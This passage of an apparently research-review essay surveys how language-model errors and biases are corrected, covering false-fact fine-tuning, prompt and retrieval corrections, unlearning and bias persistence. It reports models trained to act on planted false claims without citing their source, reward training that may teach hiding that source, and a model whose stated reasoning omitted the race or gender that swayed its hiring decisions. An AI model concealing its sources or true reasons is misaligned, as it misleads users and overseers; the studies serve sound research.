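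The researchers also studied updates to single facts, since anyone is unlikely to train a model on a floating Eiffel Tower. They chose 12 facts that the model clearly got right and built three sets of question-and-answer pairs for each, one true and two false. For the "instructed" false set, they told the model to base its answers on a false claim, such as that Britain voted to remain in the European Union, and never to admit that the claim was false. For the "immersive" false set, they described a world in which Remain had won, including the consequences, and told the model that it knew this was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so the models trained only on the questions and answers.

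To measure how much of the original belief survived, they used a truthfulness probe:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / spread of scores on unrelated text

A positive value means the model still represents the truth as truer than the claim it now states. Among models trained on the instructed sets, those that still believed the truth more strongly tended to be more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions, apparently excluding a fact about Pluto that didn't fit, and 0.77 on another. The immersive sets led to less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and most of the models trained on them came to represent the false claim as truer.

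Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the inconsistency itself causes the misalignment. That is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across a dozen facts, which differ in many ways besides how firmly the model holds them. In the maths experiment, for example, the answers the model disbelieved most were also the most absurd. The comparison between instructed and immersive sets is stronger because it keeps the fact the same, but the two sets also differ in wording. At the same level of surviving belief, the immersive sets still did less harm, so belief can't be the whole explanation.

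Corrections may have the same problem, because the truth looks like a false claim to a model that has learned a myth. If fine-tuning gets the model to state the truth while it still represents the myth as true, it is in much the same position as the model that says Remain won. The experiment didn't test this case, because its true datasets contained only facts that the model already had right. It didn't test SDF either, although the immersive sets resemble SDF in giving the model a coherent story. Screening the data would give a developer little warning, since a standard safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact set.

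### Is the truth easier to implant?

There is a good argument that fine-tuning should be able to make a model believe a true correction. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) struggled most with claims that contradict basic knowledge. A true correction usually fits with the model's other knowledge, so reasoning from first principles should support it. If a model is corrected from 450°F to 350°F, for example, the new figure could agree with thousands of recipes it learned in pretraining.

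But the argument works better for some errors than for others. First principles can help a model judge claims about oven temperatures and gravity, but not claims about who won a vote in Kansas. For facts like that, the truth has an advantage only if the model has also learned other things that depend on it. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, success was predicted by how plausible the model found a claim, which isn't the same as whether the claim is true. A model that has read a myth many thousands of times may find the correction very implausible.

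Experiments on real errors are scarce. The largest is *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024). They noticed that the usual datasets for testing edits include many questions that models already answer correctly. Before any editing, Llama 2 7B got between 37% and 61% of the questions right on three of these datasets. So for each of three models, they collected questions it got wrong, sampled about 2,000 of them, and tried seven ways of supplying the right answer.

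The corrections were less successful than earlier tests had suggested. One form of fine-tuning that scored almost 100% on the usual datasets fixed only about 60% of the real errors in two of the models. On reworded questions, every method except putting the fact in the prompt helped only slightly or made the model worse. On questions that needed a further step, such as where OpenAI's chief scientist was born, most edited models did worse than before the edit.

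GRACE was the most extreme case of a model repeating a correction without believing it. It leaves the weights alone and keeps corrections in a separate store that the model uses when a question matches. It was the best method on the exact questions it had corrected, but on reworded versions it did much worse than no correction.

Some direct edits held up when a user disputed them. When the user insisted over ten turns that the corrected answer was wrong, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B mostly kept to corrections made with ROME, while Llama 2 7B gave way regardless of the editing method. An edit can therefore survive a challenge without carrying over to new questions.

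Huang and colleagues' results are fairly strong evidence that a correction doesn't go deep just because it is true. They are weaker evidence about firmly held misconceptions. The models answered some of the reworded questions correctly before any editing, so many of the errors were probably guesses or unreliable recall. The models are also small and old, and none of the seven methods trained them on varied documents.

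Corrections pose one more difficulty that implanted falsehoods don't, because people usually correct a myth by mentioning it. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found that fine-tuning a model on documents that flag a claim as false can make it believe the claim. One of the six claims they tested, according to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres in 2024. Even when the documents named the real winner, the average rate of belief in the six claims was 39.9%. Slocum and colleagues had similarly put a warning at the top of every synthetic document, stating that its purpose was to make models believe something false, and found that this reduced belief only in egregious claims. Fine-tuning a model on fact-checks could therefore strengthen some of the myths they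 debunk, and a developer would probably do better with documents that take the truth for granted.

Nobody seems to have run the most direct experiment, which is to train a model on varied documents that presuppose the correct facts about errors it makes consistently, and then apply all the tests of depth. Correcting more than a few errors this way would also take a lot of training data. At 20 million tokens per claim, correcting 2,000 errors would take 40 billion tokens, nearly as many as all of Olmo 3 7B's post-training. A quarter of that might be enough if the corrections were plausible to the model, and one document could perhaps support several corrections. Slocum and colleagues trained a single model on 40 claims, but they used the full 40,000 documents for each.

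## How far can a prompt correct what the model has learned?

Many organisations that build products on a language model have no access to its weights, so any correction they make has to go into the prompt.

A prompt can change a model's internal representations, but only for that conversation, because it affects the activations at every later token and doesn't change the weights. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. The change was generally consistent across many layers, but general information unrelated to the conversation mostly kept its original representation.

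What a prompt can correct depends on what it contains. An instruction to be fair or careful adds no information, so it works only if the model has already learned what fairness or care involves. A deployer can add information by writing facts into the prompt in advance, such as a shop's new refund period. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents for each question and adds the relevant passages to the prompt, so nobody has to predict which facts users will need.

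### Asking a model to be fair

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested fairness instructions on Anthropic models of 810 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained with RLHF. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, adding a sentence that asked for an unbiased answer reduced the largest model's bias score by about 43%. Having the model first write about how to avoid bias reduced it by about 84%. The instruction didn't define bias, so the model must have relied on what it had already learned about bias. The effect appeared only in models with at least 22 billion parameters.

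The right answer to all these questions is "Unknown", so much of the improvement may come from the models abstaining more often. But they remained accurate when the text contained the answer, so they weren't abstaining on every question.

In another test, Ganguli and colleagues asked models whether a law professor should admit a student to a class, and changed only the student's race. When instructed to ignore race, the 175-billion-parameter model was 15 percentage points less likely to admit Black students after 50 steps of RLHF. The gap was zero after about 600 steps, and after 1,000 steps the model was 10 points more likely to admit them. With the same instruction, the model could therefore discriminate in either direction, depending on how much post-training it had received. Ganguli and colleagues take no position on which outcome is best, since that depends on the context and local law,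 but a deployer who wanted equal treatment would have had to measure the gap to find out whether the instruction had achieved it.

### Instructions in realistic settings

Anti-bias instructions also worked well in 116 short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit, which Anthropic researchers published in 2023. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks used these scenarios and a set of real résumés to test whether such instructions would still work in more realistic prompts. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions.

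With simple prompts, the racial gap in interview rates was about 2% or less in the four open models. When the researchers added Meta's name, a location and text from its careers page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2% to 11%. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6% to 9% when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed those gaps, but they returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

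The models' explanations gave no sign of the bias. For 63 résumés, changing only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, but its reasoning never mentioned either. Removing names wouldn't solve the problem, because models also favoured candidates whose résumés mentioned a historically Black college.

The gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates, as in Ganguli and colleagues' most heavily trained model. The gaps may therefore come from post-training or from the anti-bias instructions rather than from prejudices in the pretraining text. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description barely changed them. These results are better evidence that instructions are unreliable than that they fail to remove a prejudice learned in pretraining.

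*Bias after Prompting* (2025) compares bias in pretrained models with bias in the same models when adapted by prompts. The two were strongly correlated for gender, age, appearance and socioeconomic status, and moderately correlated for nationality, religion and sexual orientation. None of the debiasing prompts reduced this transfer of bias consistently across models, tasks and groups.

The problem seems to persist in newer models. *RupeeBias* (2026), which tests economic advice for people in India, added the sentence "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased" to the system prompt. This modestly reduced bias in Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had relatively little to begin with, but made GLM 5.1 more biased.

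### A kinder tone can leave the gap unchanged

Some deployers give a model a personality, and a kinder personality might seem likely to make it fairer. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, tested this by telling three models to act as people with high or low levels of traits such as agreeableness and honesty. They then measured how positive the models' writing about different groups was. For k groups with average sentiment μ₁ to μₖ, the gap is the average difference over all pairs:

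gap = 2/[k(k − 1)] × Σ |μᵢ − μⱼ|, summed over pairs with i < j

Giving a model a persona often changed its tone a lot, but only a small minority of 144 combinations of model, persona and subject showed a reliable change in the gap in tone between groups. If a model's text about two groups scored 0.3 and 0.5 on average, a persona that raised both scores by 0.2 would make the model sound kinder but leave the gap at 0.2. In GPT-4o-mini, some personas narrowed the gap between racial groups by about 0.1, while others widened the gap between religious groups by about as much.

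Personas also barely affected word associations, where the models' average bias scores were already between 0.93 and 1.00 out of 1. Feng and colleagues conclude that personas change a model's output but not its underlying associations. But all their tests measured outputs, and the word test recorded only each model's most probable answer, so a persona could have weakened an association considerably without changing the result. The personas also described character and didn't ask for fairness, so the study provides little evidence about direct instructions.

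### A probe that detected the instruction

*Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) examines how a fairness instruction changes a model's activations. It argues that if the instruction worked deeply, then whenever it turned an immoral answer into a moral one, the activations should also become much less similar to those for toxicity or bias. The paper reports that the instruction makes a moral answer more probable without a matching change in the activations.

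Such comparisons are easy to get wrong, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues found in their work on cognitive biases, *CogBias* (2026). They first trained linear probes to distinguish the models' activations on two kinds of prompt. One kind contained something likely to trigger a bias, and the other added an instruction, such as to think carefully and use only objective facts. The probes were over 99% accurate on new examples, which seemed to be excellent evidence that the models represent bias internally.

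The probes were detecting the instruction. They did well even in early layers, where a model has done little processing of meaning. Any added sentence changes the activations, so a probe can separate prompts with the sentence from prompts without it even if the bias stays the same.

The researchers then gave both prompts guidance with the same structure. For social bias, one version said that demographic information often provides useful cues about people, and the other said that it doesn't reliably predict individual behaviour. Probe accuracy was 93.9% for social bias and at least 98% for the other three families of bias. This is a better design, but the two versions still differ in a few words, which a probe could also detect. In Llama 3.3 70B, the best layer for social bias was the second of 80, which seems early for anything more than wording. When the researchers steered activations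 along the directions they had found, bias fell, but steering along random directions reduced it almost as much.

The behavioural results don't depend on the probes. Debiasing prompts greatly reduced the models' tendency to pick the first option, and they raised accuracy on social questions by 5.9%. But they lowered accuracy by 4.4% on judgement problems such as anchoring, so a prompt that corrects one bias may make another worse.

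### A supplied fact that the model treats as its own

When a prompt supplies a claim, the model can use it while still representing it as false. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train models to represent such claims as true. They wanted to give models false beliefs during safety tests without fine-tuning separately for each one, but a deployer faces a similar problem when using a prompt to correct a myth the model has learned.

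Researchers put a false fact inside a labelled tag in the system prompt and measured the belief rate, the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. An ordinary Qwen3-8B had a belief rate of 9% on simple questions. The other 91% can include responses that used the fact but said where it came from. In a related test, the model went along with the fact in 30% of responses, but usually named the source. This is good behaviour for most products, because users can check the source.

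To raise the belief rate, the researchers adapted synthetic document fine-tuning. They generated documents about thousands of false facts, put the relevant fact in the tag before each document, and trained the model to predict only the document. The model could then learn the general rule that documents after the tag are written as if the tagged fact were true. For facts not in the training data, the belief rate was 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

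The same generator wrote the training facts and these test facts. The rate was lower on false claims from two public datasets, about 16% after 100 facts and 60% after 4,000. The method also worked less well in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which acted on the tagged facts about 90% of the time but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of responses.

### Reading words of doubt from the activations

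A model could learn not to mention the tag and still represent the fact as false. To check, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of a model into words. For an activation h at layer l, it calculates:

word scores = U · norm(Jₗh)

Jₗ is a matrix that approximates how a change at layer l affects the final layer, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and U is the output matrix that gives each token a score. The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese.

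At the end of the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. The trained model averaged 0.013 and 0.010, so the lens no longer showed a difference. Refitting the lens to the trained model gave the same result, which makes it less likely that training had merely made the lens unreadable.

Training also reduced these words of doubt about false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. The model had apparently become less sceptical of system prompts in general. For a deployer whose prompts might contain mistakes, that loss of scepticism would outweigh the benefit of the training.

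The beliefs were also weaker than they appeared in the lens readings. When a user objected twice and said that authoritative sources disagreed, the trained model kept to the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained on documents about one particular fact held on to it more often. The lens readings did not predict which facts the trained model would defend (correlation 0.03).

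The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward responses that acted on the fact without mentioning the tag. This raised the share that survived both objections to 55%. But the reward measured almost the same thing as the belief rate, and it also penalised mentions of the tag in the model's reasoning. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before, so a higher belief rate after this training is weak evidence of deeper belief.

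### Looking facts up instead of storing them

Retrieval is most useful when facts change often, because an updated document takes effect at the next question. In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) compared retrieval with fine-tuning on facts that contradict what a model has learned. They chose 400 people, places and other entities and gave each one all the facts about another of the same type. For example, Paris might get London's population, area and location. They then asked 1,072 questions about the new facts.

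Putting the new facts about an entity in the prompt of Qwen3 4B gave 87.3% accuracy with no training, while models fine-tuned with LoRA needed hundreds of training steps to approach acceptable accuracy. The paper's own method, KARLA, reached 96.1%. It fine-tunes a model once to write a query whenever it is about to state a fact, and a program then inserts the answer from a database. The training loss leaves out the inserted answers, so training teaches the model to look facts up and does little to make it memorise them.

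| Popularity of the entity on Wikipedia | Facts in the prompt | Trained database lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 89.1% | 97.3% |
| Second quarter | 93.2% | 95.9% |
| Third quarter | 92.3% | 95.6% |
| Highest quarter | 77.8% | 95.6% |

Putting facts in the prompt worked least well for the best-known entities, where the model sometimes gave its memorised answer instead. A simplified calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose a retrieved passage multiplies the odds of the new answer by 100. If the model starts at 10 to 1 against that answer, it ends at 10 to 1 in favour, or about 91%. If it starts at 1,000 to 1 against, it ends at 10 to 1 against, or about 9%. A popular myth is probably like the second case, so retrieval may fail on the errors that web text repeats most.

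KARLA avoids most of this problem, but it requires training the model first, and then training it further for each new type of fact. When the database has no answer, KARLA falls back on what the model learned in pretraining.

### What a deployer can do without the weights

A deployer can correct many factual errors through the prompt. Suppose a company has 2,000 corrections of about 30 tokens each. Putting them all in the prompt would add 60,000 tokens to every conversation, whereas retrieval would add only the corrections relevant to the question. The deployer can also have the model cite the passage it used, and can test well-known facts separately, because the model is most likely to ignore the passage on those. However, a mistake in the retrieved documents can end up in an answer.

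Bias, unlike a factual error, can't be corrected by looking up a source. A deployer can write an instruction, ask for reasoning first or remove details that reveal a person's group, but none of these works reliably. Neutralising race and gender directions in the model's activations was more dependable in Karvonen and Marks's tests, but it requires access that commercial interfaces generally don't provide. Even with access, the directions may not carry over to a new prompt template. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) reports that editing them reduced bias in Gemma by 37% to 57%, but that a seemingly harmless change to the template could change how the model represented race.

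A deployer can still test whether its prompt works. An employer, for example, could run its exact prompt, including the company description and selection rules, on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent group. It would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the prompt or the provider updated the model. If the model still treats the groups differently, the remaining choices are to use a different model, find a provider that will fine-tune this one, or keep the model out of the decision.

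## Do corrections survive further training?

Other developers often train a corrected model further. For example, a company may download it and fine-tune it on customer emails. If the model then starts repeating an old myth that appears nowhere in the emails, the myth must still have been in the weights after the correction. Further training therefore tests whether a correction removed an error or only suppressed it.

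In the invented example from earlier, one developer hid a stereotype by subtracting 2.0 from its log-odds on bias tests, while the other set the association to zero. Suppose unrelated training then halves the subtraction, so that the first model's log-odds rise from 0 to 1.0. That model now gives the stereotyped answer to 73% of bias tests, while the second stays at 50% because its correction didn't depend on a subtraction.

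If a corrected model makes an old error again after further training, the cause is harder to identify when the new data contain that error. The correction may never have removed it, or the model may have relearned it. To test this, researchers can retrain the model on some of the information the correction was meant to remove and test it on the rest. They can also check whether it learns that information faster than a model that never had it.

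### Does the larger dataset win?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that corrections are fragile because they come from so little data. They treat a language model as a compressor. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p, so better prediction means shorter files. A model of limited size saves the most bits by fitting its largest dataset well, and when training on new data changes the model, its fit to the smaller datasets should worsen first.

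Their theorem concerns a model trained on three datasets together: a large one D₁ (such as the pretraining text), a smaller one D₂ (such as the alignment data) and a small disturbance D₃. It assumes that each has a Pareto distribution, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. The symbols γ₁ and γ₂ are the model's compression rates on D₁ and D₂, adjusted to make them comparable, and a lower rate means a better fit. (The printed definition of the adjustment makes higher values better, so its sign seems to be reversed.) The theorem states:

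dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), with dγ₁/dl > 0 and dγ₂/dl > 0

Here l = |D₃|/|D₂| is the relative size of the disturbance and is much less than 1. The ratio k = |D₁|/|D₂| is much greater than 1, and Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". As the disturbance grows, the fit to the alignment data therefore worsens about k times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. For Olmo 3 7B, k is about 130, based on the token counts given earlier.

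The theorem is less conclusive than it looks. It assumes training on these datasets together, but developers train on them in sequence, and the latest data can have far more influence than its size suggests. In the theorem, the model's fit to both the pretraining and alignment data also gets worse, so the result shows only that the fit to the alignment data worsens faster, not that the model returns to its pretrained state.

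Ji and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models return to earlier behaviour more easily than they move away from it. They fine-tuned three Llama models, saved a copy of each after each third of the data, and collected each copy's answers to new prompts. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower loss than training the earlier copy on the later copy's answers in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096. This could mean that going back is easier, but the earlier copies may simply have written more predictable text.

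They also trained models to write positive film reviews or safe answers, then trained them on a smaller number of opposite examples. Models that had received more of the initial training lost its effect faster at first, and then the decline levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens). However, opposite examples themselves teach the opposite behaviour, and larger models may learn faster from any data. Showing that the old behaviour had survived the initial training would require a second dataset unrelated to the first.

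### A rebound that doesn't need a memory of pretraining

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, ran that test and offer a different explanation. They define an alignment score S as the probability that a model gives an acceptable answer, then work out how one step of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes it. Each step raises the probability of the training answer and lowers the probability of whatever the model would currently output. The first effect gives a "driving force", which is small if the training data have nothing to do with alignment. The second gives a "rebound force". In the simplest version of their theory, it is:

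rebound = −S · Σ aᵢ² + (1 − S) · Σ bⱼ²

Here aᵢ is the share of acceptable answers that take form i, and bⱼ is the share of unacceptable answers that take form j. Suppose S is 0.9 and the unacceptable answers take ten equally likely forms. If the model always refuses in the same words, the rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If it refuses in ten equally likely ways, the force is −0.08.

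To test this prediction, the researchers made four safety datasets, ranging from one fixed template to answers in many styles. The models trained on narrower data lost their safety behaviour faster, even when the second dataset was Alpaca, a set of general instructions. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that varied documents implant a claim more deeply than paraphrases do. The result is weaker evidence for the theory itself, because the researchers could not measure the two forces in models this large. The theory also covers only fairly short runs of SFT.

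The formula doesn't include the pretraining data, and the rebound occurs in both directions. Models that the researchers had trained to misbehave quickly returned to normal when trained on harmless answers. Ji and colleagues' account would also predict this, because the pretraining data are still the larger dataset. But Huang and colleagues also trained a behaviour into a model, reversed it until the score was back near its starting point, and trained it in again. The model relearned faster when the first round of training had been longer, which Ji and colleagues' account doesn't explain. A correction, like an error, can therefore leave a trace even after the model appears to have lost it.

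### Facts that return without anyone teaching them

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge, so it should leave less behind than an ordinary correction. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of success. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if:

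I(U(θ), Y) = 0

I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

Nobody can compute whether a fact remains in a real model's weights, so Deeb and Roger used an indirect test. They chose unrelated facts, such as the years of unconnected events, so that knowing some wouldn't help the model guess the others. They applied unlearning to all of them, then retrained Llama 3 8B on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Any fact that came back must have still been in the weights after unlearning, because the retraining data didn't contain it.

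They measured the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-back facts divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, it was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods, one of which trained the model on wrong answers. Guessing inflates this figure somewhat. If the original model scored 60% on four-choice questions and the unlearned one 53%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but only 80% of the original's advantage over guessing would have returned. Even so, most of the knowledge survived, and it often came back even after unlearning strong enough to ruin the model's other abilities.

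The results were different for invented birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, not far above guessing. A model also learns corrections in fine-tuning, while the errors they replace come from pretraining. If the difference holds generally, a correction is easier to erase than the original error. The evidence for this difference comes from a single dataset, although *Shallow Beliefs* reports a similar weakness in implanted beliefs.

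A low recovery rate wouldn't prove that the facts were gone. If a model suppressed each fact in a different part of the network, relearning some of them might not restore the others.

More recent work has mostly confirmed the problem. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites a study that concluded unlearning is no more robust than safety fine-tuning, because both mainly obscure knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) warns that a model's internal representations may keep information that no longer appears in its outputs. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), researchers still poorly understand why unlearned knowledge returns so easily.

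### Same outputs, different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a correction survives further training if the model's outputs are perfect. They pretrained one small model on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities in both languages until almost no difference remained, so that its outputs showed about as little knowledge of Korean as the oracle's.

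When trained on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A third model, which started from random weights and learned only from the oracle's outputs, was about as slow as the oracle. An experiment with multiplication and division gave the same pattern. Since the models' outputs had matched, the difference must have come from what was left in the weights. Speed alone can't show whether that was intact knowledge of Korean or only useful pieces of it. Deeb and Roger's test is more informative on this point, because a model can't recover a specific year from pieces that don't contain it.

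### Does copying into a fresh model make removal hold?

Distilling a model after unlearning may make the correction last longer. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's output probabilities. Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to a model, then distilled it into a student that started with random weights. The student kept the wanted abilities but relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly than its teacher, in some cases about as slowly as a model pretrained without the relevant data.

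Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β scales the noise, and α sets the amount of damage, from 0 (no change) to 1 (none of the old weights remain). More damage made the removal more durable but took longer to repair. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute.

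The evidence is weaker for realistic models. With Gemma 2 2B, the method made dangerous knowledge harder to relearn, but it lowered general performance on MMLU by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect the cause was too little repair training, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

Distillation can also pass on more than a developer intends. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that seem unrelated to the trait. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student partly learned a numerical task this way, although the researchers had filtered out digits and any words used in the task's prompt. This worked when the student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities, but not when it was trained only on the teacher's sampled text. That student was an already trained Qwen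 model. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that teacher and student need not share initial weights, pretraining data or an architecture.

Little seems to have leaked in Lee and colleagues' best cases, since their students would otherwise have relearned faster. But these students also learned by matching the teacher's probabilities, so a developer who relies on distillation should test the student rather than assume that nothing leaked.

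### A lost correction doesn't always restore the old answer

The studies so far mostly concern knowledge that developers want to remove. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) instead tested changed facts that a developer wants to keep. Across 254 combinations of model, method and data, they edited facts in a model, fine-tuned it on unrelated reasoning questions and checked whether the edits remained.

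Most sets of edits faded, but by very different amounts. On one set of facts, full fine-tuning reduced the success rate of edits by an average of 4.5% in GPT-J and 74.4% in Llama 2 7B. Across three models, the average reduction was 38% for full fine-tuning and 29% for LoRA.

AlphaEdit protects other facts by changing a matrix only along directions they hardly use. Its edits survived further training less well than those made with MEMIT, a related method without that restriction. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, training with LoRA reduced the success rate from 93% to 50%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that later training can freely overwrite the directions AlphaEdit uses because they barely affect the training loss. Freezing the edited layers didn't help. In one test with 1,000 edits, success fell from 100% to 91% when they trained every layer, but to 60% when they trained only the layers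 without edits.

When fine-tuning undoes a correction, the original answer does not always return. One model originally answered Paris when asked where the engraver Laurent Cars worked. An edit changed this to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered London. In another example, the original answer did come back. A lost correction is therefore not enough to show that the old belief survived, and a developer has to check which answer replaced it.

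### When the new data teach the bias again

Work on social bias started with much smaller models that sort text into categories. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) studied hate-speech classifiers built on RoBERTa. These classifiers often flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim". They trained a classifier with a penalty for relying on the names of groups, then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned it without the penalty on new examples. The table shows the results when both sets of examples came from the same source.

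| Training | Gap in false alarms between groups | Harmless news sentences classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| New examples only, no penalty | 21.5 | 68.6% |
| Two rounds, no penalty | 17.7 | 75.4% |
| Two rounds, penalty in the first | 10.0 | 81.4% |
| New examples only, with penalty | 4.8 | 84.1% |

Much of the improvement survived the second round of training, though penalising the bias during that round worked better. The benefit also carried over to some other tasks and datasets, but it was less stable when one model was corrected for several biases.

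Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) got a less encouraging result with the same kind of model in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They reduced the gender associations in RoBERTa's word representations, then fine-tuned it to identify people's occupations from online biographies. However much they reduced the associations, the classifier still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the biography used "he" as when it used "she".

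Steed and colleagues also trained a model with no pretraining, and its pattern of errors across occupations was almost the same (correlation 0.93). The biographies must therefore have been enough to teach the bias, so the pretrained model's errors don't show that its old bias survived. In a second task, detecting toxic comments, the correlation was lower (0.64), and pretraining seemed to matter somewhat more.

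The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Jin and colleagues changed how a classifier used group names in a task similar to the one it was later fine-tuned on. Steed and colleagues changed general word associations, then fine-tuned the model on data that was itself biased. But correcting that data isn't simple. When they balanced the number of men's and women's biographies in each occupation, the pretrained model's bias hardly changed, possibly because the wording of the biographies still differed by gender.

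Tests on newer models don't settle whether corrections survive further training. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on debiased text and got inconsistent results across benchmarks. Some of the apparent improvement may have come from fine-tuning itself rather than the debiasing. *RobustDebias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies social biases, but it tested BERT, another older model. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) found that its debiasing method transferred between variants of a model. It takes this as confirmation that biases from pretraining persist through fine-tuning, but the result doesn't show whether the correction would persist too.

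When a bias returns after a company fine-tunes a debiased assistant, the original correction may have been shallow, or the company's data may have reintroduced the bias. A developer could test this by fine-tuning one copy of the assistant on the company's data and another on text that never mentions people. If the bias returns in both copies, the correction was probably shallow. If it returns only in the first, the company's data are the more likely source, and a deeper correction might not have prevented it.

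## Does correcting the pretraining data work better than fine-tuning afterwards?

If an error can survive fine-tuning and return later, it may be better to stop the model from learning it in the first place. A developer can remove, rewrite or label documents in the pretraining data, or add documents that state the facts or values it wants the model to learn. It can do this throughout pretraining or only in midtraining, a late stage in which the model trains on a smaller, selected set of documents before fine-tuning.

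### Removing, rewriting, labelling and adding

In a hypothetical example, 100 documents in a corpus discuss the same question. Ninety repeat a myth and ten state the truth, and the model's probabilities match these proportions. The developer has a detector that finds 72 of the 90 documents that repeat the myth.

| What the developer does | Myth | Truth | Probability of the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
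| Nothing | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Removes the 72 detected documents | 18 | 10 | 36% |
| Labels the 72 as bad, then asks for good text | 18 | 10 | 36% |
| Rewrites the 72 to state the truth | 18 | 82 | 82% |
| Adds 800 true documents | 90 | 810 | 90% |

Removal works poorly here because the myths the detector misses still outnumber the truth. The detector would have to find 89 of the 90 myths to raise the probability of the true answer above 90%. Adding documents needs no detector, but someone has to know the right answer and produce a lot of text.

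Labelling puts a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of each piece of text. After training, the developer starts every prompt with the "good" marker. The model can still learn grammar and other facts from the bad text. It also learns any myth that text contains, and would presumably repeat it after the "bad" marker, so labelling separates the error from the model's normal output without removing it from the model.

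### Feedback from the start of training

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) made an early controlled comparison of pretraining and fine-tuning in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens and used automatic scorers to rate each sentence or line of code. The three separate goals were to avoid toxic text, avoid personal information and follow a style guide for Python code.

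Labelling gave the best overall trade-off between these goals and general ability. It reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and labelling every sentence worked much better than labelling every document. Filtering was also effective, but on two of the three goals it reduced general ability more than any other method.

To compare this with fine-tuning, the researchers took models trained normally on 50% or 90% of the data and used labels only for the rest. The score for producing personal information was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels on the last half and 0.0023 with labels on the last tenth. The fully labelled model was also more resistant to an automated search for prompts that would trigger unwanted outputs. The search needed ten rounds to bring it to the score that a fine-tuned model had after one.

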